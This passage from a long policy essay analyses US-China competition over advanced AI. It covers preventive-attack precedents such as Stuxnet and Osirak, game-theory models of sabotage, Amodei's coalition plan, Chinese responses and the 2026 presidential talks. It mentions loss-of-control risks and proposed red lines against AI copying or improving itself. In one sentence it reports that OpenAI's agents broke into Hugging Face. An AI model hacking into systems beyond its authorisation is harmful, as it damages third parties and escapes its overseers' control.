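Governments have faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China tested a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help stop the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of a strike. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and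 China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

American deliberations did not slow the Chinese programme. The case fits the model well, because officials expected only a small fall in American power and saw serious risks in attacking. It also supports Arnold's doubts about observation, since American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and it used enriched uranium. The comparison with AI is limited because the United States was much stronger than China and expected to remain so. If China faced American superintelligence, it would be the weaker side and might expect to lose far more.

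On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq could start it. Iraq lost its most visible route to plutonium, but Saddam Hussein then put many more people and much more money into a secret programme to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack helped turn an unfocused effort into a determined attempt to build a bomb. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme. The raid may therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb, but it also made Iraq try harder and hide its work better.

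Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little to punish Israel, whereas China and the United States could do each other enormous harm. Israel also had one main target, while the American AI industry consists of several companies with many sites.

The closest precedent for deniable sabotage is Stuxnet, a malicious computer program that researchers discovered in 2010. Journalists and security experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted responsibility. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay to the programme range from almost nothing to about two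 years. Iran did not start a war in response, but it expanded its cyber forces, and American prosecutors later accused Iranian hackers of attacking banks in the United States.

Stuxnet shows that a state can damage an important programme without provoking a war, though the damage may be modest and temporary. A similar delay would matter more in AI if competitors were only months apart. But AI is easier to preserve than a centrifuge plant. Losing one data centre need not destroy a finished model, because a company can keep copies elsewhere. An attack would also hurt people with no connection to weapons, because the data centres that could support a military project also serve ordinary businesses.

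None of these cases involved an attack on a country that could reply with nuclear weapons. They are better evidence that governments take preventive attacks seriously than that China would attempt one against the United States. They also suggest that if China did attack, it would prefer a method it could deny.

### RAND's models of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use game theory to study when the two countries could avoid this outcome. In their model, two identical countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by taking resources away from safety. Exactly one country will build AGI first, and the other will adopt it later for a different payoff. Both know the same facts about the benefits and risks.

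In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries accelerate when the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risks of rushing. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues conclude that shared knowledge of the dangers is needed to change the incentives. The countries in the model cannot attack each other, so it leaves out the possibility that the one falling behind might attack before the race ends.

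*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage as a choice open to the United States and China. In the simplest version, they face a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Root then adds repeated interaction, the chance to strike first and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, and finds that each makes the situation less stable.

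The result for repeated interaction is surprising, because repetition often helps people escape a prisoner's dilemma by letting them punish a cheat later. But punishment is less useful if the cheat could have a decisive weapon by then. Root finds that cooperation to limit the spread of AGI can become possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as loss of control, misuse and others acquiring AGI.

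Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that under MAIM, the possibility of sabotage will keep both countries from making a bid for dominance, so that serious attacks are rarely necessary. But in Root's basic game, the countries do sabotage each other, and both end up poorer than if they had cooperated. Both outcomes depend on how large a prize the winner can expect.

Fearon disputes the size of that prize in his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over a country with well-protected nuclear forces, because that country could still inflict terrible damage. This implies a smaller f, and Fearon himself explained why a large f can cause war. If he is right about AGI, neither country has good reason to launch a preventive attack, although Mueller warns that leaders might still strike out of exaggerated fear.

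The other contributors disagree about how to reduce the danger. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks competition at the present speed is the main threat because it encourages corner-cutting. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that conventional arms control could work, because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart and inspections could reveal valuable secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military systems recognisable, for instance by requiring them to use distinct hardware. Rivals could then see more easily whether a project was a military threat. The cartel would have to include China to provide that reassurance, so it is a different kind of coalition from Amodei's.

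### Riding out the transition

Two other RAND proposals try to make an attack less useful instead of threatening one. Frelinger and Mueller assume that believing the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming advantage is itself dangerous. Their Rideout strategy draws on measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry better able to survive an attack, and would develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. It would not try to slow AI down, and it would keep as many options open as possible.

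Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", starts from the view that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields. Neither the United States nor China would then face a single moment when it was about to lose everything. He recommends that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, though he doesn't expect promises alone to overcome their distrust. He also recommends that the United States collect better intelligence on foreign AI, continue investing so that it does not fall far behind, and, most importantly, prepare society for misuse and accidents.

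In the preventive-war model, a gradual transition keeps each fall small, and strong defences make sabotage less likely to succeed. Weapons that can counter the other side's new weapons reduce the fall further. If both countries succeeded with such a strategy, they would have little reason to strike, but neither would gain military superiority. A coalition therefore could not adopt Rideout fully and still carry out Amodei's original plan, though it could adopt the parts that protect its own members.

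Mazarr's approach is less reassuring if he is wrong about the pace. He admits that a single, profound threshold could change how both governments see the race. His critics could also point out that an agreement not to attack is hardest to trust when one side is about to gain a decisive advantage. Even then, a resilient AI industry would still be useful, whereas a threat to destroy the rival's industry might provoke a crisis.

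Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, treat stability between competing powers as a precondition for the benefits of AI, because people cannot build institutions for living with advanced AI while their governments are close to war. In Amodei's plan, superiority comes first, and sabotage is most tempting before that superiority is achieved.

### The case for offering terms

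Supporters of the entente strategy can reply that renouncing superiority would not remove the danger of sabotage. American companies would continue to improve their models for commercial reasons, and Chinese leaders might expect the American lead to become military power whatever Washington promised. They could also sabotage American AI during a dispute over something else, and Mueller notes that either country might attack the other's AI industry in a war over Taiwan. If China might attack anyway, the coalition has good reason to protect itself and to keep enough of a lead to survive a setback.

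China may also prefer not to sabotage American AI, because an attack would interrupt research that it could copy. Mueller suggests that China could let the United States pay for the breakthroughs, obtain the results through espionage and then try to put them to better use.

Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits with rivals if they stop competing is the more distinctive part of the answer. A state that expects to do fairly well after losing has less reason to risk an attack. In the example with a fall of 0.10, attacking is better than waiting by 0.3. A reliable promise of an extra 0.033 in every later period, a thirtieth of the prize, would be enough to make waiting as good as attacking. The coalition might therefore be able to secure peace by giving up much less than its victory is worth.

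The commitment problem arises again here, because the coalition would have difficulty making its promise credible. If Chinese leaders saw only a one-in-four chance that the coalition would keep its word, the offer would have to be four times as large, about 0.133 in every period, which is more than the fall in power that worried them in the first place. Hendrycks and Khoja think that Russia, for instance, would take no comfort from American assurances that superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

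Mueller suggests that reassurance is more credible when the benefits offered continue over time and depend on good behaviour, and when neither side has much to gain by breaking the agreement. It is also more credible when a country remains vulnerable to punishment for breaking its word. A coalition that shared useful technology early, while China could still do it serious harm, would therefore be more believable than one that waited until it was invulnerable. But "robust military superiority" would remove much of that vulnerability, and sharing technology early could shorten the coalition's lead.

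A coalition might alarm Beijing less than the United States acting alone. Mueller thinks a multinational AI project could reassure Beijing even if it excluded China, provided that America's allies appeared able to restrain Washington. Amodei's plan could have this effect only if it gave those allies real influence.

There is also some room for direct reassurance. The American think tank CNAS (2026) saw better prospects for AI diplomacy after the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. But Mueller warns that countries judge each other mainly by their actions, and that a rival will usually find something to confirm its suspicions. Amodei's later wish to undermine autocracies from within makes that easy for China, because the Communist Party could fear losing power even if the coalition kept every promise about sharing AI.

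## How Chinese officials and scholars have answered

Most Chinese replies to the entente strategy deal with its parts, such as chip controls, the accusations about distillation and the idea of a club of democracies. Few take up the bargain Amodei offered in 2024. The people who reply also differ in how much they can reveal about Beijing's intentions:

- Government ministries speak for the state. Their statements are good evidence of what Beijing will defend in public and what it has signed, but say little about its private plans.
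- State media work under the Communist Party's supervision, so they show which arguments the Party is content to spread. Global Times, a tabloid that belongs to the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, is usually more combative than the diplomats.
- Scholars have more room to disagree. A few advise the government, while the rest mainly show the range of opinion it tolerates.
- Company leaders know what their own labs are trying to build. They do not make foreign or military policy, and they have investors to impress.

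### The government's position

China's government rejected the idea of an AI coalition a year before Amodei proposed one. On 18 October 2023, the day after Washington extended its chip controls, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a summit in Beijing. The government said in the initiative that every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. It also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain.

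The government also condemned using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs. Beijing would presumably extend this criticism to Amodei's hope that free information and uncensored AI services will weaken dictators. In the Initiative, China called for AI to remain under human control and for major powers to be prudent with military AI, but did not promise to forgo any weapon.

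China's official line on chip controls has hardly changed since October 2022, when Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing the controls to protect its technological hegemony. The Commerce Ministry used similar language about distillation on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

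The ministry is right that distillation is common. But Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, while Anthropic does not publish Claude. The spokesperson also did not address Anthropic's complaint about fraudulent accounts. The threat of countermeasures is more useful as evidence of Beijing's intent, because Beijing would lose credibility if it did nothing.

Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he also asked Washington to keep restricting China. A Reuters journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it on 14 September. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026) gives his full three-sentence reply. Guo called for open and inclusive development and warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. He did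 not mention Amodei, chips or the United States, possibly because Xi was due in Washington ten days later.

### What China offers other countries

Beijing has also made other countries its own offer. In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its 13 points include help with data centres and power supply, open-source software, shared safety testing, and training for developing countries. That day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He warned delegates, many from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

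A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Caixin Global (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. The organisation operates outside the United Nations system, although the UN's secretary-general attended the ceremony. China also promised developing countries 5,000 places on specialised AI courses, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). In September Xi offered the BRICS group of emerging economies an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform.

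| | Amodei's coalition, as of June 2026 | China's offers |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Aligned democracies first, then any country that meets the standards | All countries, whatever their political system |
| What members get | Advanced chips, new medicines, joint defence and shared intelligence | Open models, training, help with infrastructure and a say in AI rules |
| Conditions at home | Safeguards against AI-powered repression | None based on how a country governs itself |

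China asks less of other countries than the entente strategy does, but it also offers less, since it does not promise to defend anyone and cannot match American chips. Its offer still weakens Amodei's claim to speak for democracies, because Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections and both signed in Shanghai. But signing requires little of them and does not stop them from buying American AI.

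An organisation with a headquarters and 37 members is better evidence of intent than a speech. It suggests that Beijing wants to influence the rules developing countries adopt, and wants those countries to use Chinese technology. The free release of Chinese models is less certain to continue. It attracts users to companies that would struggle to sell closed models against American competition. If those companies catch up, they may have less reason to give away their best work.

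### The 2025 ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by Chinese entities. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a Senate committee that no other frontier company had gone so far.

Companies gave the most practical answer. Zhipu, a Beijing lab, quickly advertised free usage and much lower prices to Claude users who switched to its models. This shows how a ban can send customers to a competitor, though not that they got an equally good product. Anthropic also lost at least one researcher partly over its rhetoric. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left for Google DeepMind, wrote that he strongly disagreed with its anti-China statements, citing its description of China as an "adversarial nation". A country that competes for Chinese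 scientists has some reason to care about such departures.

Chinese critics often say that Anthropic's security arguments are a cover for its business interests. However, an Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A firm that cared only about money might accept that loss to win favour in Washington, but the decision fits sincere belief at least as well.

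### State media on Anthropic

Over the following year the state press regularly attacked Anthropic. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the company's May 2026 paper on AI leadership "inexplicably ill-timed" because it recommended tougher measures against China instead of dialogue. At the end of August Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, attacked Anthropic in an article that opens with Amodei's vision of a "stunningly beautiful" future. The campaign was already under way when Amodei published his September essay.

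Global Times answered that essay within a day or so. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) reproduces the commentary in full under a headline that accuses the American "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script. The writer concedes that rapid AI progress has created safety risks shared by all of humanity, including loss of control, but objects to the order of Amodei's plan. Amodei would first "strangle" China by withholding chips, stopping distillation and guarding model weights, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown, with conditions. The writer groups this plan with Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain with friendly countries. The writer also argues that China supplies too much of the world's AI for anyone to exclude it, and that splitting the industry would raise the risk of losing control.

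This is a fair summary of Amodei's sequence, but the commentary is wrong that he wants to keep China out of global governance altogether. He writes that pacing worldwide will require China's cooperation. People Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) also quotes him as writing that his measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator whom Global Times interviewed for that article, called the combination contradictory. Xiang, not the newspaper, called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile".

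A country can restrict a rival and negotiate with it at the same time. The United States and its allies limited technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years in which the superpowers signed their arms control treaties. But those treaties recognised rough nuclear parity, and Salib doubts that China would accept a deal that keeps it in second place. Xiang's objection is therefore stronger as a prediction that China will refuse than as a claim that the strategy contradicts itself.

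Global Times then widened the attack to the whole American debate. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) interviewed experts who argued that Americans who want to slow down and those who do not are both trying to contain China. They have a point on the narrow question of who should lead, because Amodei and the politicians who opposed a moratorium all wanted the United States to stay ahead. Two days later, Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) observed that the companies calling for restraint were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

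These responses were a poor guide to what the Chinese government would do next. Within two weeks of the Cold War commentary, Xi agreed in Washington to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. State media had encouraged readers to distrust Amodei, but had not ruled out a deal with the US government.

### Scholars who fear AI, and one who wants a national project

Some Chinese scientists share Tegmark's fear of losing control of AI. Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, he said, the risk existed because people had found no way to keep AI from exploiting human weaknesses. In the long term, he argued, nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humans, and finding a solution might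 take decades. He wanted people to keep effective control of every weapon that uses AI, and suggested the Council consider a working group on the subject.

In March 2024 Zeng joined Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Western scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in proposing red lines for AI after a meeting in Beijing. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That rule would forbid the fully autonomous form of recursive self-improvement. It also resembles the "speed limits" that Amodei outlined in November 2026, so he and the Chinese scientists most worried about AI have some common ground.

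Xue Lan of Tsinghua University also signed. His signature is better evidence of official thinking than most, because he chaired the expert committee that drafted China's national principles for AI governance in 2019. But the red lines are not Chinese law. The government has adopted the general phrase about human control without committing itself to the specific limits.

Zhu Songchun draws nearly the opposite lesson from the power of AI. He left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In March 2023, as a member of China's top political advisory body, he proposed that the country treat general AI as a modern equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. He regards general AI as the commanding height of international competition for the next decade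 or two and compares its influence to that of the atomic bomb.

But Zhu does not want China to copy American labs. He compares language models to parrots, which learn from huge numbers of examples without understanding what they repeat. He prefers the crow, which can work out from a few observations that passing cars will crack its nuts and that a red light makes it safe to collect them. A machine like the crow would understand cause and effect, set its own tasks and act on built-in values. It should also need much less data and computing power. If Zhu is right, chip controls restrict the wrong input, and China could overtake by a route Amodei is not watching. So far the evidence favours language models, since the most capable systems of 2026 descend from them. Still, his proposal shows that the argument for a race has influential Chinese supporters, who reason much as Aschenbrenner does.

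Scholars of international relations have focused on Amodei himself. Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, told Global Times that cheap Chinese open-source models threaten Anthropic's business, and that Amodei wants restrictions to protect it. A Fudan University analysis of his June 2026 essay is more measured. It treats the essay as a blueprint for reshaping the international order, and notes that the essay's proposals "overlap closely" with Anthropic's commercial interests. This overlap is a reason to check Amodei's estimates of the danger from China, especially where he gives no evidence, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong.

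Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, written for the state newspaper China Daily, report that in June 2026 the American government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically verify who its users were, so it took both models offline everywhere. Wang and Zhang see the order as a return to Cold War tactics and consider export controls an outdated tool for AI. The event they describe should also worry the coalition's supporters, because an order against "all foreign nationals" covers the citizens of Japan, Britain and every other country that Amodei hopes will join.

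Other Chinese commentators saw Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a warning. According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, several argued that American companies promote stories about national security to show how important they are, and that those stories strengthen the state's claim to control them. This argument applies whatever Amodei's motives are, because the entente strategy requires AI companies to work closely with governments, and a company that describes its product as the key to military power gives its government a strong reason to take charge of it.

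### Whether China is running the same race

Amodei believes that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI even if the democracies stopped. Testing that belief requires distinguishing the Chinese government's priorities from those of China's companies and armed forces.

The government's most detailed plans concern the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The guidelines call for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, but set no date for building AGI or superintelligence. A government that believed the first superintelligence would settle the balance of power would have little reason to care so much about how widely AI was used in 2027.

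There is evidence on the other side. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or the much more modest "general-purpose AI". Analysts who expect a race tend to choose the first translation, but the Politburo's short statement does not make clear which meaning was intended.

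China appears to be spending less on AI than America, but the gap is poor evidence of what China wants because export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his problem and that money never had been. Bank of America estimated that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to $98 billion) in 2025, with more than half coming from the government. Early that year, four American companies together planned to spend over $300 billion, though not all of it on AI.

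Company leaders are much more open about wanting to build AGI. Liang described it as DeepSeek's destination. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's main objective in February 2025, and that September he called it only a step towards artificial superintelligence. Alibaba was then investing 380 billion yuan over three years in cloud computing and AI. But in January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. These companies are in the same commercial race as OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever the State Council's priorities.

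The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi told the Party congress to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The American analyst Elsa Kania showed in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese strategists expected fighting to become too fast for human minds and saw AI as a chance to leap ahead of the United States. Their view resembles Amodei's picture of AI as a source of military superiority.

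The army's purchases look more ordinary. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 for *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). Much of the equipment was for analysing intelligence, predicting when machines would need repair, and guiding unmanned vehicles. In 2024 their colleague Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts and found that many of the experts worried about unreliable systems, poor data and American superiority. A secret superintelligence project would not appear in public contracts or journals, so these studies can only show that the visible effort is conventional.

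Western analysts draw different conclusions from this record. Chhabra, who works for Anthropic and was defending its policy, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let the Communist Party close the gap. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET hold a similar view of China's ambitions for different reasons. They argue that Chinese institutions are pursuing general AI partly through methods other than language models, including brain-inspired ones, so foreigners who compare only chatbots may miss it. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, thinks national power depends more on spreading a technology through the economy than on inventing it first. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares Anthropic's beliefs about China to religious dogma.

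The public evidence partly supports Amodei's argument. Chinese labs are trying to build AGI, and the armed forces want whatever advantage AI can give them, so he is right that China would keep advancing if Americans paused. But the government's published plans do not treat AI development as a race to superintelligence, which weakens the claim that only an American victory can prevent a Chinese one. Still, the government's priorities could change quickly. If Beijing concludes that the United States means to gain military superiority through AI, Zhu's national project will look more attractive, and the state could build on the support it already gives the AI industry.

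### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese presidents agreed in 2026 to hold government talks on AI. Officials from the two countries had already met once, in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden. They met again in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes this meeting as the first AI dialogue under the presidents' agreement. Trump answered calls for a slowdown that month by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

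At the Washington summit on 24 and 25 September, the leaders agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. CBS News reported that the White House said both leaders had agreed on that term, but China's announcement refers to AI instead.

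The summit produced no limits on AI development. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump intended to leave regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

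The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said what he expected from the November round in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says the plan was to share methods of testing models and set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

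Even a basic channel could be useful against covert sabotage. If a training run failed mysteriously or a swarm of agents attacked foreign computers, the two governments could ask each other whether it was deliberate. They would still have to decide whether to believe the answer, and neither has agreed to let the other inspect its labs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. If this American official's account of a private conversation is accurate, the agreement goes beyond the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weak word, since it would cover an officer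 who takes ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets. Both countries could keep that promise while building all the AI-powered weapons they wanted.

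## The objection that there is no such race to win

Trump and Xi both want their countries to lead in AI, but Bauschard points out that countries can lead in different things at the same time. One might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but objects that Amodei moves from a Chinese lead to Chinese military domination with almost no steps in between. He asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. He thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if China could hack American weapons and the Americans could neither detect the attack nor recover from it.

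### Power from using a technology widely

Jeffrey Ding argues from history that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry. He argues that spreading one through an economy takes large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it.

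He bases this on three industrial revolutions. To explain Britain's early rise, Ding emphasizes the spread of iron machinery, which the country's many skilled mechanics could build and repair, over cotton and a few famous inventors, which often get the credit. A century later Germany led the new chemical industry, yet the United States became the strongest economy because manufacturers of all kinds adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding attributes this to American businesses adopting computers more widely, with help from universities that trained far more software engineers.

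If AI follows this pattern, the coalition could have the best model for years and still lose ground to a rival that used slightly worse ones everywhere. That rival need not be China, which Ding has argued elsewhere is better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, explain why this spread takes so long. They separate invention, innovation (turning an invention into a useful product) and diffusion (the social process by which people adopt it). Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with a new language model, a legal research tool that runs on it, and the work of persuading law firms to use the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric factory. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later,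 after they had redesigned their buildings, reorganised the work and retrained their staff.

Armies have to change in similar ways. Bauschard notes that a better model is not enough to field a drone, which also requires minerals, components, a factory, and soldiers who know how to use it. Chhabra (2025) says in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his Senate testimony for Anthropic, that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is over twice as large as America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. These figures support the objection more than his own argument, because a modest American lead in models might only offset China's industrial advantage.

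Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, adds that sensors can observe and weapons can strike automatically, but people still have to judge what a war is for and which risks are worth taking. He concludes that more automated armies will depend on people even more. This may be true of generals but is less true of pilots, since *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that both sides in the war in Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission.

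Anthropic accepts that adoption matters. Chhabra told the Senate that America could "sprint ahead" in frontier models and still "lose the marathon" if its companies and armed forces were slow to use them. A better reply to Ding is that powerful AI could help people adopt it, which electricity and computers could not do. As Amodei defines it, powerful AI could redesign the factory, write the software and train the staff, so it might spread much faster than any technology in Ding's cases.

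Events in 2026 support part of that reply. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in April 2025, and within about a year AI was doing most of the programming at Anthropic. AI spread quickly there because the work is digital, mistakes are fairly easy to find, and the staff wanted the tool. Hacking is an even clearer exception to slow diffusion, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any industry having to reorganise first. A small team with a capable enough model could do serious damage to a country long before its own economy had adapted to AI.

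The essay's claim is stronger wherever people have to build physical things or trust a machine with lives. A shipyard, a hospital or an air force cannot change as quickly as a software company, and better models have not yet removed that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against drawing conclusions from single products. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they were puzzled that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them new supporters, since one release is weak evidence about the long-term path. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute them. Evidence of rapid adoption would do so, but so far it comes mostly from software.

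### How knowledge leaks between rivals

Law professors Arbel and Tokson object that a race needs a finish line. The space race had one because somebody could be first on the Moon. In military AI, countries keep gaining new abilities, and Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could only "win" for good by conquering its rival, destroying its rival's ability to do AI research, or frightening it into permanent submission. They think American politicians should say so openly if that is what they mean.

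Arbel and Tokson also argue that a fast leader can speed up its competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, so other labs knew where to put their effort. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leaders have stayed ahead for decades in two technologies, stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the finest chips. Those leads depend on factories and on practical know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. Amodei can answer that his strategy relies on this kind of lead, because it restricts access to chips and the machines that make them.

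Arbel and Tokson recognise that recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for their argument. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down, and they think competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. But competitors would catch up only if the leader slowed down. If Chinese labs stayed nine months behind while some measure of AI capability rose fourfold every year, the leader would be about 2.8 times ahead on that measure. If self-improvement raised the rate to a hundredfold a year, the same nine months would put the leader about 32 times ahead. The gap would narrow only when the leader reached a limit that the follower had not yet reached.

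Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and one of the best-known critics of the race story, accepts that a decisive lead is possible. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote his view that AI might "at some point" let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes that China is trying to get such a lead.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

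Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing to superintelligence to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and add that neither the US nor China has shown the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

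China's published plans are mostly about using AI in the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China that they saw no sign of a large state project to build AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, argues that a state trying to build AGI by Silicon Valley's methods would have to pool its scarce computing power, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so.

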